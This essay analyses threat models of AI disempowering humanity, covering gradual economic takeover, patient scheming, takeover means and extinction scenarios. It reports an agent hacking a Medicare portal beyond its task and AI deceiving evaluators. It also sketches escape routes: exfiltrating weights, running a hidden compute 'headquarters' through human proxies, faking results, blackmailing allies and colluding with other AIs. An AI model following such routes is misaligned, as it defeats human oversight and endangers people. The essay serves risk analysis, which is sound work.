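The conclusion covers both relative and absolute disempowerment. People who are relatively disempowered have a shrinking share of power but may live better than ever, while people who are absolutely disempowered can no longer secure what they need. Suppose AI systems control 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while everyone else's grows by 5%. After 35 years, the AIs would control just over half of the world's wealth, and people would be five and a half times as rich as they are now. This relative disempowerment could become absolute if the AIs began to outbid people for things in limited supply, such as farmland and energy.

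The argument depends most on its third step, which the researcher Tom Davidson thinks proves less than it seems to. His *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people will stop earning wages, but points out that some of them will still own the companies, land and machines. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition among copies may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. Owners would also decide what to buy, which limits how harmful to people an AI-made culture could become. Davidson therefore expects gradual change to leave a few people with enormous power, unless the AIs are misaligned. He guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering everyone is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

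This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it doesn't help the great majority, who own almost nothing. It also assumes that ownership will continue to bring control. British monarchs once had a good deal of say over how to spend tax revenue. The tax authority still collects it in the king's name, but he no longer has that say. An investor whose AI chooses the investments, votes the shares and reports the results could end up in a similar position. Davidson would answer that an aligned AI would tell the investor what was happening. That is probably right if its developer trained it to serve the investor. But an AI that faithfully serves a company or a ministry might not put any particular person's interests first, even those of the person nominally in charge.

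### An AI that waits

These arrangements would be very convenient for a scheming AI, one that hides its real aims until it can act on them. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky suggests that such an AI's best strategy may be to "do absolutely nothing". It would be as honest, helpful and harmless as possible, so that no one had a reason to suspect it. People would put it in charge of more and more, and would make it more capable themselves. By the time it wrote everyone's code and had everyone's trust, things would be "over before they start". Karnofsky works at Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, so he has no obvious interest in making trustworthy AI look suspect.

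The strategy is hard to counter because an honest AI and a perfectly patient schemer would both pass every test of behaviour. If there was one chance in ten that the AI was a patient schemer, a thousand days of flawless behaviour would not lower that chance, only the chance that it was an impatient or careless one. Researchers might find signs of deception by examining the AI's internal workings, but Karnofsky doubts that this would convince many people if the AI had never done anything wrong.

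Christiano's essay explains how such an AI might arise without anyone intending it. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an AI that wanted influence would perform well to get it. If training rewards systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano considered it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also saw a reason for hope, because training changes a system gradually and so may produce one that roughly does the right thing before any version is sophisticated enough to pretend.

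In this version, people lose control quickly. Once they could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, the schemers would have little reason to keep behaving. Christiano expects the loss of control to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery is hardest. It might also happen without violence. Generals might give an order that automated systems ignore, and might then depend on those same systems to deal with the problem.

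Waiting has its own risks for an AI. Companies keep replacing their models, so a patient AI gains little unless its successors share its goals. Waiting also gives people time to get better at detecting such AIs. Karnofsky says that even a few months with AIs of roughly human ability could provide "millions of person-years" of work, some of which could go into making later systems safe. He also suspects that AIs at different companies would struggle to coordinate, in which case one could expose another. The agents that broke into company systems in mid-2026 did not wait, but they are weak evidence that a more capable AI would be equally impatient, because people learn most easily about the AIs that act too soon.

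The insurer would need different defences against the two dangers. If its AI merely pursues a bad target, an auditor can ask it why complaints have fallen and may get a truthful answer, but a scheming AI would deceive the auditor. Even a perfect test for scheming would not flag the AI that wrote the rejection letters, because that AI was doing what the company had asked.

### Whether lawful power would be so bad

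Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, objects to treating peaceful and violent takeovers as the same disaster. He thinks AIs may get legal rights, do better work than people and accumulate most of the world's wealth without cheating or hurting anyone. Barnett considers violent disempowerment wrong, but thinks that a peaceful transfer could be good. Very capable AIs could earn what they wanted, so they would have less reason to steal it. (Whether peace really would serve an AI better is a separate question.)

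Barnett defends the moral part of this view by imagining silicon robots that behave exactly like people and feel happiness and pain as people do. If these robots lawfully came to own most things, he sees no objection that wouldn't apply equally to a group of humans getting rich. People who worry about peaceful takeovers therefore need to name a moral difference between those robots and the AIs they fear.

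Nobody knows whether real AIs would feel anything, and Barnett concedes that a peaceful AI civilisation could be worthless, for instance if nobody in it were conscious. People are also responsible for what they create. Someone raising children who were certain to become extremely powerful would have reason to take unusual care in shaping their character, even though the children would have every right to succeed.

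Another answer is that AIs could cause serious harm without breaking the law. They could buy up farmland and use it for something else until people could not afford food. Every sale would be voluntary, and farmers might get an excellent price, but people who had sold nothing could still starve. Human societies limit such outcomes with taxes, welfare and new laws, but these depend on people keeping political power after they have lost economic power. Barnett's robots seem harmless partly because they are so much like people that we expect them to care whether their neighbours eat.

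So Barnett is right that a lawful transfer would be far better than a massacre, and the difference matters to anyone deciding which risk to reduce first. But the transfer might not remain peaceful, and people might not do well under it. Both depend on the AIs' goals, and so does the likelihood of a violent takeover.

### What it would take to get the power back

People have delegated power before and kept the right to withdraw it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation is not in itself disempowerment, because people may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Davidson adds that the process would be slow enough for people to study the problems as they appeared, with help from AI much better than today's, and that people would have more reason to act as they lost more.

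Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that people would act. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe with no real opposition, and for including feedback that makes the slide worse but none that slows it. He argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Depositors who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of superintelligence could likewise cause a social upheaval before any superintelligence existed, and AI development might then take a different path or reverse.

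This makes a smooth, unnoticed decline less likely, but resistance does not always succeed. Christiano's essay already includes popular movements for reform, which he expects to be badly directed, and countries that slow AI down and then fall behind. The history of monarchy also supports Jedlička up to a point, because some British kings resisted losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Later kings, who knew of those examples, gave up their remaining power more quietly. A handover to AI might also involve open conflict, in which case the outcome would depend on who was stronger by then.

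*The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, a 2025 research summary, describes eight ways in which people could lose control for good even if developers had learned to build AIs that shut down when told to. In some of them, nobody gives the order. Shutting the AIs down may cost too much, as it did for the insurer, or any organisation that does it may lose to competitors that don't. The few people who can shut the AIs down may like things as they are, and everyone else may come to agree because AIs produce most of their culture.

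In other cases, people may lose the option of shutting an AI down. They may come to believe that AIs have feelings and that shutting them down is wrong, or the law may give AIs a right to continue. Owners may remove the off switch because they fear a rival will hack it. Selection could have the same effect. If some AIs happen to get in the way of their own shutdown, those AIs are more likely to still be running years later, and developers may copy the systems that have lasted.

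The last obstacle is that everyone may need to act together. Davidson thinks this is manageable, because a few governments and companies control the leading systems, deal with one another repeatedly and could use trustworthy AI to help them agree. The research summary is more pessimistic, because each party would gain most if all the others switched off their AIs first, and by the time it mattered they might get only one chance to act together. Karnofsky says many people in the AI industry are racing willingly because they do not believe in the danger or do not mind it, so an agreement among those who want to slow down would not bind them.

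Davidson's confidence that people can respond as problems appear is more convincing for an industry or a country than for a single firm. Within two years, the insurer could no longer go back to working without the AI, and no problem had yet appeared. It could have kept that ability by always employing at least 750 people who regularly decided real claims without the AI's help. But their wages would have been a permanent cost that its rivals did not pay, so the company would probably have needed a law requiring every insurer to do the same.

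## Power taken against resistance

An insurer that had kept enough trained staff could switch its AI off, so an AI that wanted power would have to take it from people trying to stop it. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky names three things that tend to decide a long conflict between nations: which side starts with more resources, which side is defending its own territory, and which has better technology. In a conflict with AIs, people would start with almost all the resources and would be defending their own territory. He concludes that AIs would probably need a big lead in technology, the kind that lets a few people with guns defeat many without them.

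Writers who think an AI could win mostly describe it making money, winning human allies, breaking into computer systems, and building or capturing weapons. According to AISafety.info, a superintelligence would probably use several of these methods at once. Combining them would help the AI if it could fall back on one when another failed, but not if each depended on the success of the one before.

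### Somewhere to run

An AI could gain power without a body, although people often object that it would need one. A person locked in a room with a good internet connection could still hire staff, run a company and steer machines from a distance. AISafety.info gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions without meeting anyone.

A more serious objection is that people could unplug the AI. Karnofsky accepts in an essay on Cold Takes that if everybody realised AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore need what he calls a headquarters, which is property where they could run safely. A human ally might rent it for them, so it would officially be human property and the authorities might not notice anything odd.

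A headquarters could be fairly small. By the earlier estimate, one copy of a leading 2026 model needs about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A good AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ at its peak and perhaps a third of that in practice, so it could run two copies. Ten thousand copies would need 5,000 chips and roughly seven megawatts of electricity, which is a small data centre by current standards. At $2 per chip per hour, a common price in 2025, the rent would be about $88 million a year. Ten thousand copies could not defeat humanity, but they would make up a large research organisation, and nobody would know to switch it off.

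The AI would first have to get its weights off its developer's servers unnoticed, and somebody would have to sign a lease and pass the identity checks that AI agents still struggled with in 2025. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might instead stay where they were and fake their results, to appear to be working for the company while working for themselves. The company could catch them by checking what its chips were doing, or by noticing that it was paying for work it never received.

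A headquarters that survived its first months would be harder to shut down. Karnofsky compares it to a small country that others hesitate to attack because it could do them serious damage. People might know that the AIs there wanted independence and had behaved badly, but not how dangerous they were. He also doubts that using few AIs would make the world safer, because a single AI that began copying itself would then have little competition for servers.

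### Money

Money would pay for servers, property and people. The rent in the example, split among 10,000 copies, is about $8,800 per copy per year. A programmer earns many times that, so a copy that could do a programmer's job remotely would easily cover its rent.

However, it might struggle to find customers at that price. If the developer sold access to the same model, anyone could buy the same work for little more than the cost of running the model, and the escaped copies would make hardly any profit. They would do better if they were much more capable than any other AI on the market, or if they stole. Karnofsky and AISafety.info both mention financial trading, but other traders have AI too. Satoshi's fortune came from an invention that millions of people later came to value, which is hard to plan.

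Money also depends on other people's cooperation. Banks can freeze accounts, courts can seize buildings, and a human who holds property on an AI's behalf can keep it. An AI could therefore do the most with its money while nobody suspected it, and might lose most of that money as soon as open conflict began.

### Human allies

People could own things for an AI, go to places it could not reach and vouch for it. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might recruit them through deceit, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs were in charge. A threatened political leader or company head could be more useful than thousands of ordinary recruits.

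Most of the evidence concerns persuasion by argument, which Karnofsky considered an overrated risk in July 2025. He said that adding a million scientists to a field would make it advance much faster, but adding a million experts in persuasion would achieve very little. Political campaigns spend enormous sums on changing votes, yet researchers rarely find large effects. He thought the studies that had found AI very persuasive had mostly asked about things that people had hardly considered and would not act on.

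In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much more skilled human persuaders than earlier studies had. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win £1,000. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the AI moved opinion by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7.

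The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

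Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than those who had chatted about something else, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. This partly answers Karnofsky, but donating part of a £1 bonus is very different from helping an AI against humanity. The effects also faded. The AI's effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and after about four and a half months neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

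An AI that had to hide its purpose would find persuasion harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters an AI assistant for everyday use. After four weeks, some of the assistants began to argue against their users' views on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

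The hidden persuader had few opportunities, but this explains only part of the result. Forty per cent of its users never met the argument, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to make it more likely. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations across all users. If all of that came from the 60% who met the argument, they moved by about 0.057, a sixth of the 0.36 that one open conversation achieved. Passing remarks evidently persuade much less than an argument does.

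An AI that advised a minister would more easily get a chance to persuade, because the minister would raise the subject. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it. Participants' views moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

An AI looking for helpers also wouldn't need to change the average person's opinion. If it talked to 100 million people and won over one in a million, it would have 100 helpers. Email fraud works this way, and it doesn't require brilliant arguments. Karnofsky worries about AI companions, because people who love an AI may do what it asks, though he dismisses the idea that AIs could talk any stranger into anything. He also suggests that AIs could win sincere supporters by pointing out how badly people treated AIs.

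Recruits can change their minds, however. If each of 100 helpers had a 1% chance per year of going to the police, the chance that none had done so would be about 37% after one year and 13% after two. The AI could reduce this risk by letting its helpers believe they worked for an ordinary company, but then it could not ask them to do anything obviously wrong.

### Breaking into computers

An AI that broke into computer systems could gain things it would otherwise need money or allies to get, including servers to run on and secrets to use for blackmail. It might also be able to disable equipment that people would need in a fight. Breaking in requires flaws in the target's systems and the skill to find them, and AI's skill at this increased very quickly in 2026.

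AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models took control of their target part of the network in every completed run, without human help, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, so a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 of them.

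The conditions favoured the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and that the network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no real users, and the goal was narrow. But AISI thought better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might improve the models' results.

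Real defenders would make such attacks harder, though perhaps less than hoped. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which teams from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, broke into two organisations that run essential services. Only one noticed the initial break-in and contained it. Current models also fail at many tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, and its predecessor solved 34.

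Karnofsky considered cyberattack even more overrated than persuasion, mainly because past attacks had achieved little. Physical attacks on power stations and waterworks had done much more harm than hacking. After a hack, staff usually restarted the systems by hand within hours. Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine had been "pretty underwhelming". He thought a catastrophic attack would require AI that could replace a whole team of specialists, and that by the time such AI existed, people would have bigger problems. He also pointed out that defenders could take more equipment offline, demand more proof of identity, and go back to something like the world of 1990, measures they rarely take because of the inconvenience. Friendly hackers could use the same AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them.

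The 2026 tests suggest that AI is getting close to replacing the team of specialists, but they do not weaken the rest of Karnofsky's case. A model that can take over a company's network still cannot stop an engineer from restarting a pump. However, his case is about how much damage cyberattacks could do to the public, and an AI looking for computers to run on would try not to do any. Past disruptive attacks are a poor guide to intruders who want to go unnoticed. Nobody disconnects a network because of an intrusion they have not found, and an organisation that depends on AI for most of its work cannot easily go back to working as it would have in 1990.

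### Weapons and new technology

Karnofsky takes new technology most seriously of the four means. He argues that people rule the planet because they invent things, so invention is also the most likely way for something else to replace them. He finds it very hard to imagine AIs taking over as long as they cannot, even with plenty of help, do research as well as a good human team. By that standard, the danger was still some way off in October 2026, when OpenAI's agents, working alone, failed at most research tasks of a few hours.

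Others think AI could transform warfare. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that a country with even a small lead in AI could use it to speed up its AI research until nobody could catch up. The country could then develop missile defences, huge swarms of drones, and cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, and so defeat its rivals with little harm to itself. Supporters of another view, which the paper calls the "replacement doctrine", expect AI to take over much of people's work but not to let one side prevail over all the others.

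The dominance doctrine assumes that the country would stay in control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that an AI that escaped control might become dominant instead. A government would already have built an army and connected it to the AI, so the AI would not have to build one in secret. Karnofsky describes a similar possibility, in which people manufacture large numbers of robots without knowing that AIs have left themselves a way to take control of the robots. If people kept AI out of their weapons, an AI would have to make its own, and factories large enough to equip an army are hard to hide. This difficulty would not apply to weapons that could kill everyone without an army.

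Even a large technological lead might not be decisive. Nuclear powers rely on submarines and mobile missile launchers that an enemy cannot find, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that they could protect them with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect that spies would soon steal any advantage.

Fearon's argument is good evidence against one state defeating another without bloodshed, but it applies less well to an AI. Nuclear weapons deter governments because governments have cities to lose. If copies of a hostile AI were running in data centres across the defenders' own countries, the defenders might have no targets outside their own territory. A war that destroyed the AI's hardware would still harm it, and that might make it cautious. But people could exploit that caution only if they were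 willing to wreck their own economy.

### Whether people would see it coming

Karnofsky argues that there would probably be warning signs if an AI were gathering money, allies and weapons, but that people might still not stop it in time. He compares the situation to a revolution. A government often knows that many of its people are unhappy, yet open revolt can spread very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

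A break-in in Australia shows how slowly people can discover even an AI's clumsy misstep. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and messages that a minister released to parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried to get unpublished data from one Australian agency and failed, then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of past runs. The company emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, and nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in more than a week after that.

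OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or kept any access to the portal, and nothing suggests that it was after power. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the government's anger at the delay. The government then set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for a law on AI safety in 2027. People did respond to the warning, but they took months, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to take over AISI's network. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would presumably also leave fewer traces than this agent did.

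### Rival AIs

If many companies and governments had powerful AIs, perhaps none of the AIs could overpower all the others. In his essay, Karnofsky accepts that such a balance of power might restrain one ambitious country or company. But he thinks it would not help if the AIs wanted something different from people and worked together, because the outcome would then depend on the combined strength of the AIs against that of all the people. He simply assumes in the essay that they would work together. By 2025, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would be problems of coordination, because AIs at different companies might fail to work together.

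Suppose that one company's AI wants to recruit the leading AIs of four other companies into a conspiracy. It cannot be sure which of them are loyal to people, and a loyal one would report the plan. If each has an even chance of being loyal, the chance that none of the four reports the plan is one in sixteen. If each has only a 10% chance of being loyal, that chance rises to about two in three. These figures treat the four AIs as independent, but developers train their models in similar ways, so the AIs may well be all loyal or all disloyal. In the even-chance case, this makes the conspiracy more likely to succeed than one in sixteen, so having several companies may protect people less than it appears to.

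AIs that did find one another would still need an agreement they could trust. No court would enforce it, and the strongest AI might turn on the others once they had won. A weaker AI might therefore do better by telling people about the plan in return for a reward. Karnofsky would like companies to offer such deals to misaligned AIs and to make their promises believable. It may be difficult to convince AIs, because researchers often deceive AIs in experiments, and later AIs will be able to read about it.

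AIs might also be better than people at keeping agreements. Rendall and colleagues mention the hope that advanced AI could help countries make binding commitments to each other. If it can, AIs may be able to make binding commitments to each other too. OpenAI's agents communicated across separate runs in mid-2026, although they all belonged to one developer. AIs might not need to plan in advance. One could begin and the rest could join when it seemed to be winning, as in a revolution.

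Disagreement among hostile AIs would not necessarily save people either. Karnofsky thinks humanity would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons. Five AIs fighting one another for control of the world's power stations would still be dangerous to people. He is more hopeful if most AIs are loyal, because the side with 90% of the resources has usually won, and the loyal AIs could help find and stop the others.

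A hostile AI far enough ahead of its rivals could avoid this problem, because it would need only copies of itself. If the number of AIs grew 25-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, a six-month lead would give it five times as many AIs as a rival. It would then outnumber four such rivals combined, even if all the rivals' AIs were loyal.

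## Whether an AI could kill everyone

An AI that outnumbered all its rivals might defeat humanity and still be unable to kill everyone. Eight billion people live across every continent and thousands of islands, and some would survive almost any disaster. RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could kill everyone despite this.

### RAND's search for a way

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published RAND's study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and then tried to refute this. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they counted only literal extinction. They asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it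 would try. They gave no probability because they doubted that forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, were much use to governments.

The team examined three scenarios: nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the planet. A convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis, but failing to find one could not prove it.

An AI might start a nuclear war if a government gave it a part in launch decisions, if it deceived the people who make those decisions, or if it took control of the weapons. The RAND team took the dangers of deception and unauthorised control seriously. But The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, reports that the team found no plausible way for a nuclear war to end in extinction. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads in total. To kill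 eight billion people directly, each warhead would have to kill about 670,000 on average, and most people don't live in cities that large.

Famine would probably kill more people than the explosions, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Vermeer argues that even the worst fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Much less ash than the meteor produced might still kill everyone, but people can store food, fish and move, and the team concluded that some would probably survive.

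Heating the planet came closer to refuting the hypothesis. Even if an AI sped up ordinary climate change, people would still have somewhere to live, though they might have to move to the poles. But industry can already make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat" but was unsure what AI would contribute to it.

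An AI's main problem would be secrecy. It would need something like a new branch of heavy industry, with factories, raw materials and a great deal of energy, and would have to hide it from international monitors. If people found out, they would have good reason to bomb the factories. Doing this secretly looks close to impossible today, but it would be much easier if AI already ran the chemical industry and wrote the inspectors' reports. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much control people have given AI by then.

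### The last few thousand people

The team could not decide whether AI was likely to cause extinction through disease, but could not rule it out. Vermeer thinks an engineered pandemic could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could help it spread quickly across the world. An attacker would still have to deal with the few people the pandemic missed.

Vermeer says a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill all but one person in every two million.

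| Share of humanity killed | Survivors worldwide | Survivors in a city of ten million, if they were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million | 100,000 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | 10 |
| 99.99995% | 4,000 | 5 |

The last column shows a weakness in this reassurance. A few thousand people can revive the species only if they can find one another. If 8,000 people survived because they happened to be immune, they would be scattered across the world in ones and twos, and many might never meet anyone else. But if 99.99% of people died, every large city would still have enough survivors to form a village.

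People the disease never reached would be in a better position, since whole communities would survive together. The share of humanity that a disease kills is the share it infects multiplied by the share of infected people who die. If a disease killed everyone who caught it but failed to reach one person in a thousand, eight million people would live. An attacker who had made a disease as deadly as possible would still have to infect everyone, which is most of the problem. Vermeer expects that communities would inevitably isolate themselves once they saw a pandemic that could end the species, and calls this the key limitation.

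Isolation can protect a population even from a severe pandemic, such as the influenza of 1918. According to *The emergence of a suburban penalty during the 1918/19 influenza pandemic*, a study of Malta that also discusses other islands, about 22% of the people of Western Samoa died. Neighbouring American Samoa kept infected ships out and had no deaths from influenza. But isolation is a fragile defence. A single ship brought the influenza to Western Samoa, and people who have escaped a disease for years are unusually vulnerable when it arrives.

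Humanity's survival after a global pandemic may depend less on the most isolated people than on larger places that could close their borders and feed themselves. Iceland alone has nearly 400,000 people. Some Indigenous groups in the Amazon avoid all contact with outsiders, but according to *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, the evidence that most of them can survive in the long term is flimsy. One group that made contact in 2014 had only about 40 members. A global pandemic would remove the loggers, miners and drug traffickers who cause many of these groups' troubles, but 40 people could not be relied on to rebuild a population.

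Such places would need a warning in time, which they might depend on AI systems to give, and they would have to stay closed for as long as the danger lasted. If they managed both, the AI would have to attack them one by one. By then the people who ran its power stations and repaired its computers would be dead or in hiding. The team expected that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down, so the AI would stop working before it had killed everyone.

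*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of why people hold different opinions about AI risk, includes a sceptic's argument that even capable groups avoid biological weapons, partly because they cannot protect themselves from them. Although an AI cannot catch a disease, it has almost the same reason for caution as a government as long as it needs people to keep it running.

The study accepts that an attacker might combine several methods, so that no single method had to be as deadly. If two disasters each killed 99.9% of people, and surviving one made nobody more likely to survive the other, only 8,000 people would live through both. In practice, the same people would tend to survive both. For example, people on a remote island with its own food supply would be safer than most in a pandemic and in most wars. Multiplying the two survival rates therefore overstates how many people a combination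 of methods would kill, though probably not if one of the disasters were something like extreme heating, which would affect the island too.

Survivors could also die out later. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a small population without a functioning society would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so it might face a high risk of extinction even if it was large enough to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki note that forecasts of extinction mean little unless they specify a period. An attack might leave a 99% chance that someone was alive ten years later but a much lower chance that anyone was alive after a thousand.

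### Four things the AI would need

From these scenarios, Vermeer and colleagues derived four requirements for an AI that was to cause extinction:

1. It must aim at extinction. An AI with some other purpose would have no reason to search for the last survivors.
2. It must control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants. Otherwise it can only make plans.
3. It must persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide what it is doing for long enough. If people understood the plan early, they could refuse to help and shut the AI down.
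4. It must be able to carry on without people, because the work would not be finished when society collapsed.

Vermeer concludes that an AI lacking any of the four requirements would fail. One can't make up for another because they apply at different times. Secrecy and great skill at deceiving people help an AI before the attack, but they are useless afterwards, when nobody is left to repair a transformer.

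Vermeer also thinks that somebody could plausibly build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps without meaning to, since companies are already trying to make AI more autonomous and researchers have observed AI deceiving people. An AI that met one requirement would probably be more likely to meet the others. For example, an AI good enough at research and planning to gain control of factories would probably also be good at deceiving people, and could work on robots to replace them. People may also supply some of the requirements by connecting AI to physical systems where it is useful.

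Vermeer does not think the risk justifies halting AI development, because people greatly value the benefits they expect from it. The article in Scientific American instead recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful heat-trapping gases, watching more closely for new diseases and investing in AI safety research. These measures would help against an attack by an AI or a government, but would help less against an AI that already controlled the government.

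### Extinction that nobody aims at

The most doubtful of the four requirements is that the AI must aim at extinction. Vermeer says that none of the three scenarios the team studied could happen by accident, which is convincing because all three are attacks. But *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how people might die out without an attack.

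In their story, robots gain legal rights in some countries, do nearly all paid work and become most of the world's customers and voters. Food becomes scarce because farmland earns more when it is covered with solar panels. Pollution that poisons people but not robots gets worse. People protest, but they have little money and few votes. The robots quickly kill those who turn to violence, and most of the rest starve within a few years, although nobody set out to end humanity.

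This does not quite refute Vermeer and colleagues, because Critch and Tsimerman also cover outcomes in which only "almost all humans" die. A family that fishes off a remote coast would not starve because a distant country stopped growing wheat. But a growing machine economy, unlike a pandemic, doesn't stop. If it kept taking land and polluting the sea, it would eventually reach the remote coast, even if no machine was looking for the family. In this story, extinction therefore doesn't require an AI that aims to cause it. It still requires machines that can run an economy without people, and an economy that keeps expanding when most of its former customers are dead.

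In other stories by Critch and Tsimerman, people have the aim instead. In one, countries program their drone armies to retaliate automatically at certain borders. Small incidents trigger larger ones, and the drones keep fighting as the people they were defending die. In another, a robotics company at war with governments protects its own staff from a disease and then releases it, hoping to bargain for their safety. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies. The staff presumably survive, so humanity would not go extinct unless something else killed them. People who start a war usually want to survive it, so the danger they pose differs from that of an AI that has no use for survivors.

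In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that one species wipes out another in one of three ways: by competing with it for resources, by hunting or consuming it, or by changing its environment until it can no longer live there. They did not think AI was doing any of these to people. AI did not compete for resources, because people gave it everything it used, and it could not physically hunt anyone. Its effect on the climate was small compared with that of construction or transport, and people decided how many data centres to build.

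Richards and colleagues accept that this could change. If machines ran the mines, ships, power stations, chip factories and cable-laying without people, a superintelligence might decide that people were a waste of resources. But building such an economy would take a long time, and they call each major step a checkpoint, where people could see the danger growing and intervene. They add that governments should not build autonomous weapons of mass destruction, whether or not superintelligence is possible. They consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence possible but very unlikely, and do not want it to distract governments from harms that AI already causes.

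A student of mathematics and philosophy at Dartmouth College published a response soon afterwards. The student accepts that people controlled AI's supplies in 2023 but argues that competition between countries could weaken that control, and that a patient, scheming AI could pass the checkpoints without revealing its intentions. The student also objects that Richards and colleagues never showed that the probability of extinction was low, although their case for addressing other problems first depends on it.

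Both sides are partly right about checkpoints. Nobody could build a fully automated supply chain for computer chips in secret, so people would have years to act. But each step towards it would look like a gain in productivity, just as each decision not to replace a departing employee did to the insurance company. A checkpoint helps only if somebody decides beforehand what will happen when it is reached, and Richards and colleagues do not explain who would give the order to stop or why competitors would obey it.

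One of the RAND report's own examples raises a harder problem. To show that intelligence does not decide which species survive, the report cites the plants that spread across the land in the Devonian period, over 350 million years ago. They changed the atmosphere in ways that may have helped wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than a plant. This is good evidence against the view that the cleverer species always wins. But the plants had no aim, plan or ability to deceive, and they lacked nearly everything on RAND's list. They only kept growing and changed the air as they grew, and a self-sufficient machine industry could do both.

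### Control first, killing later

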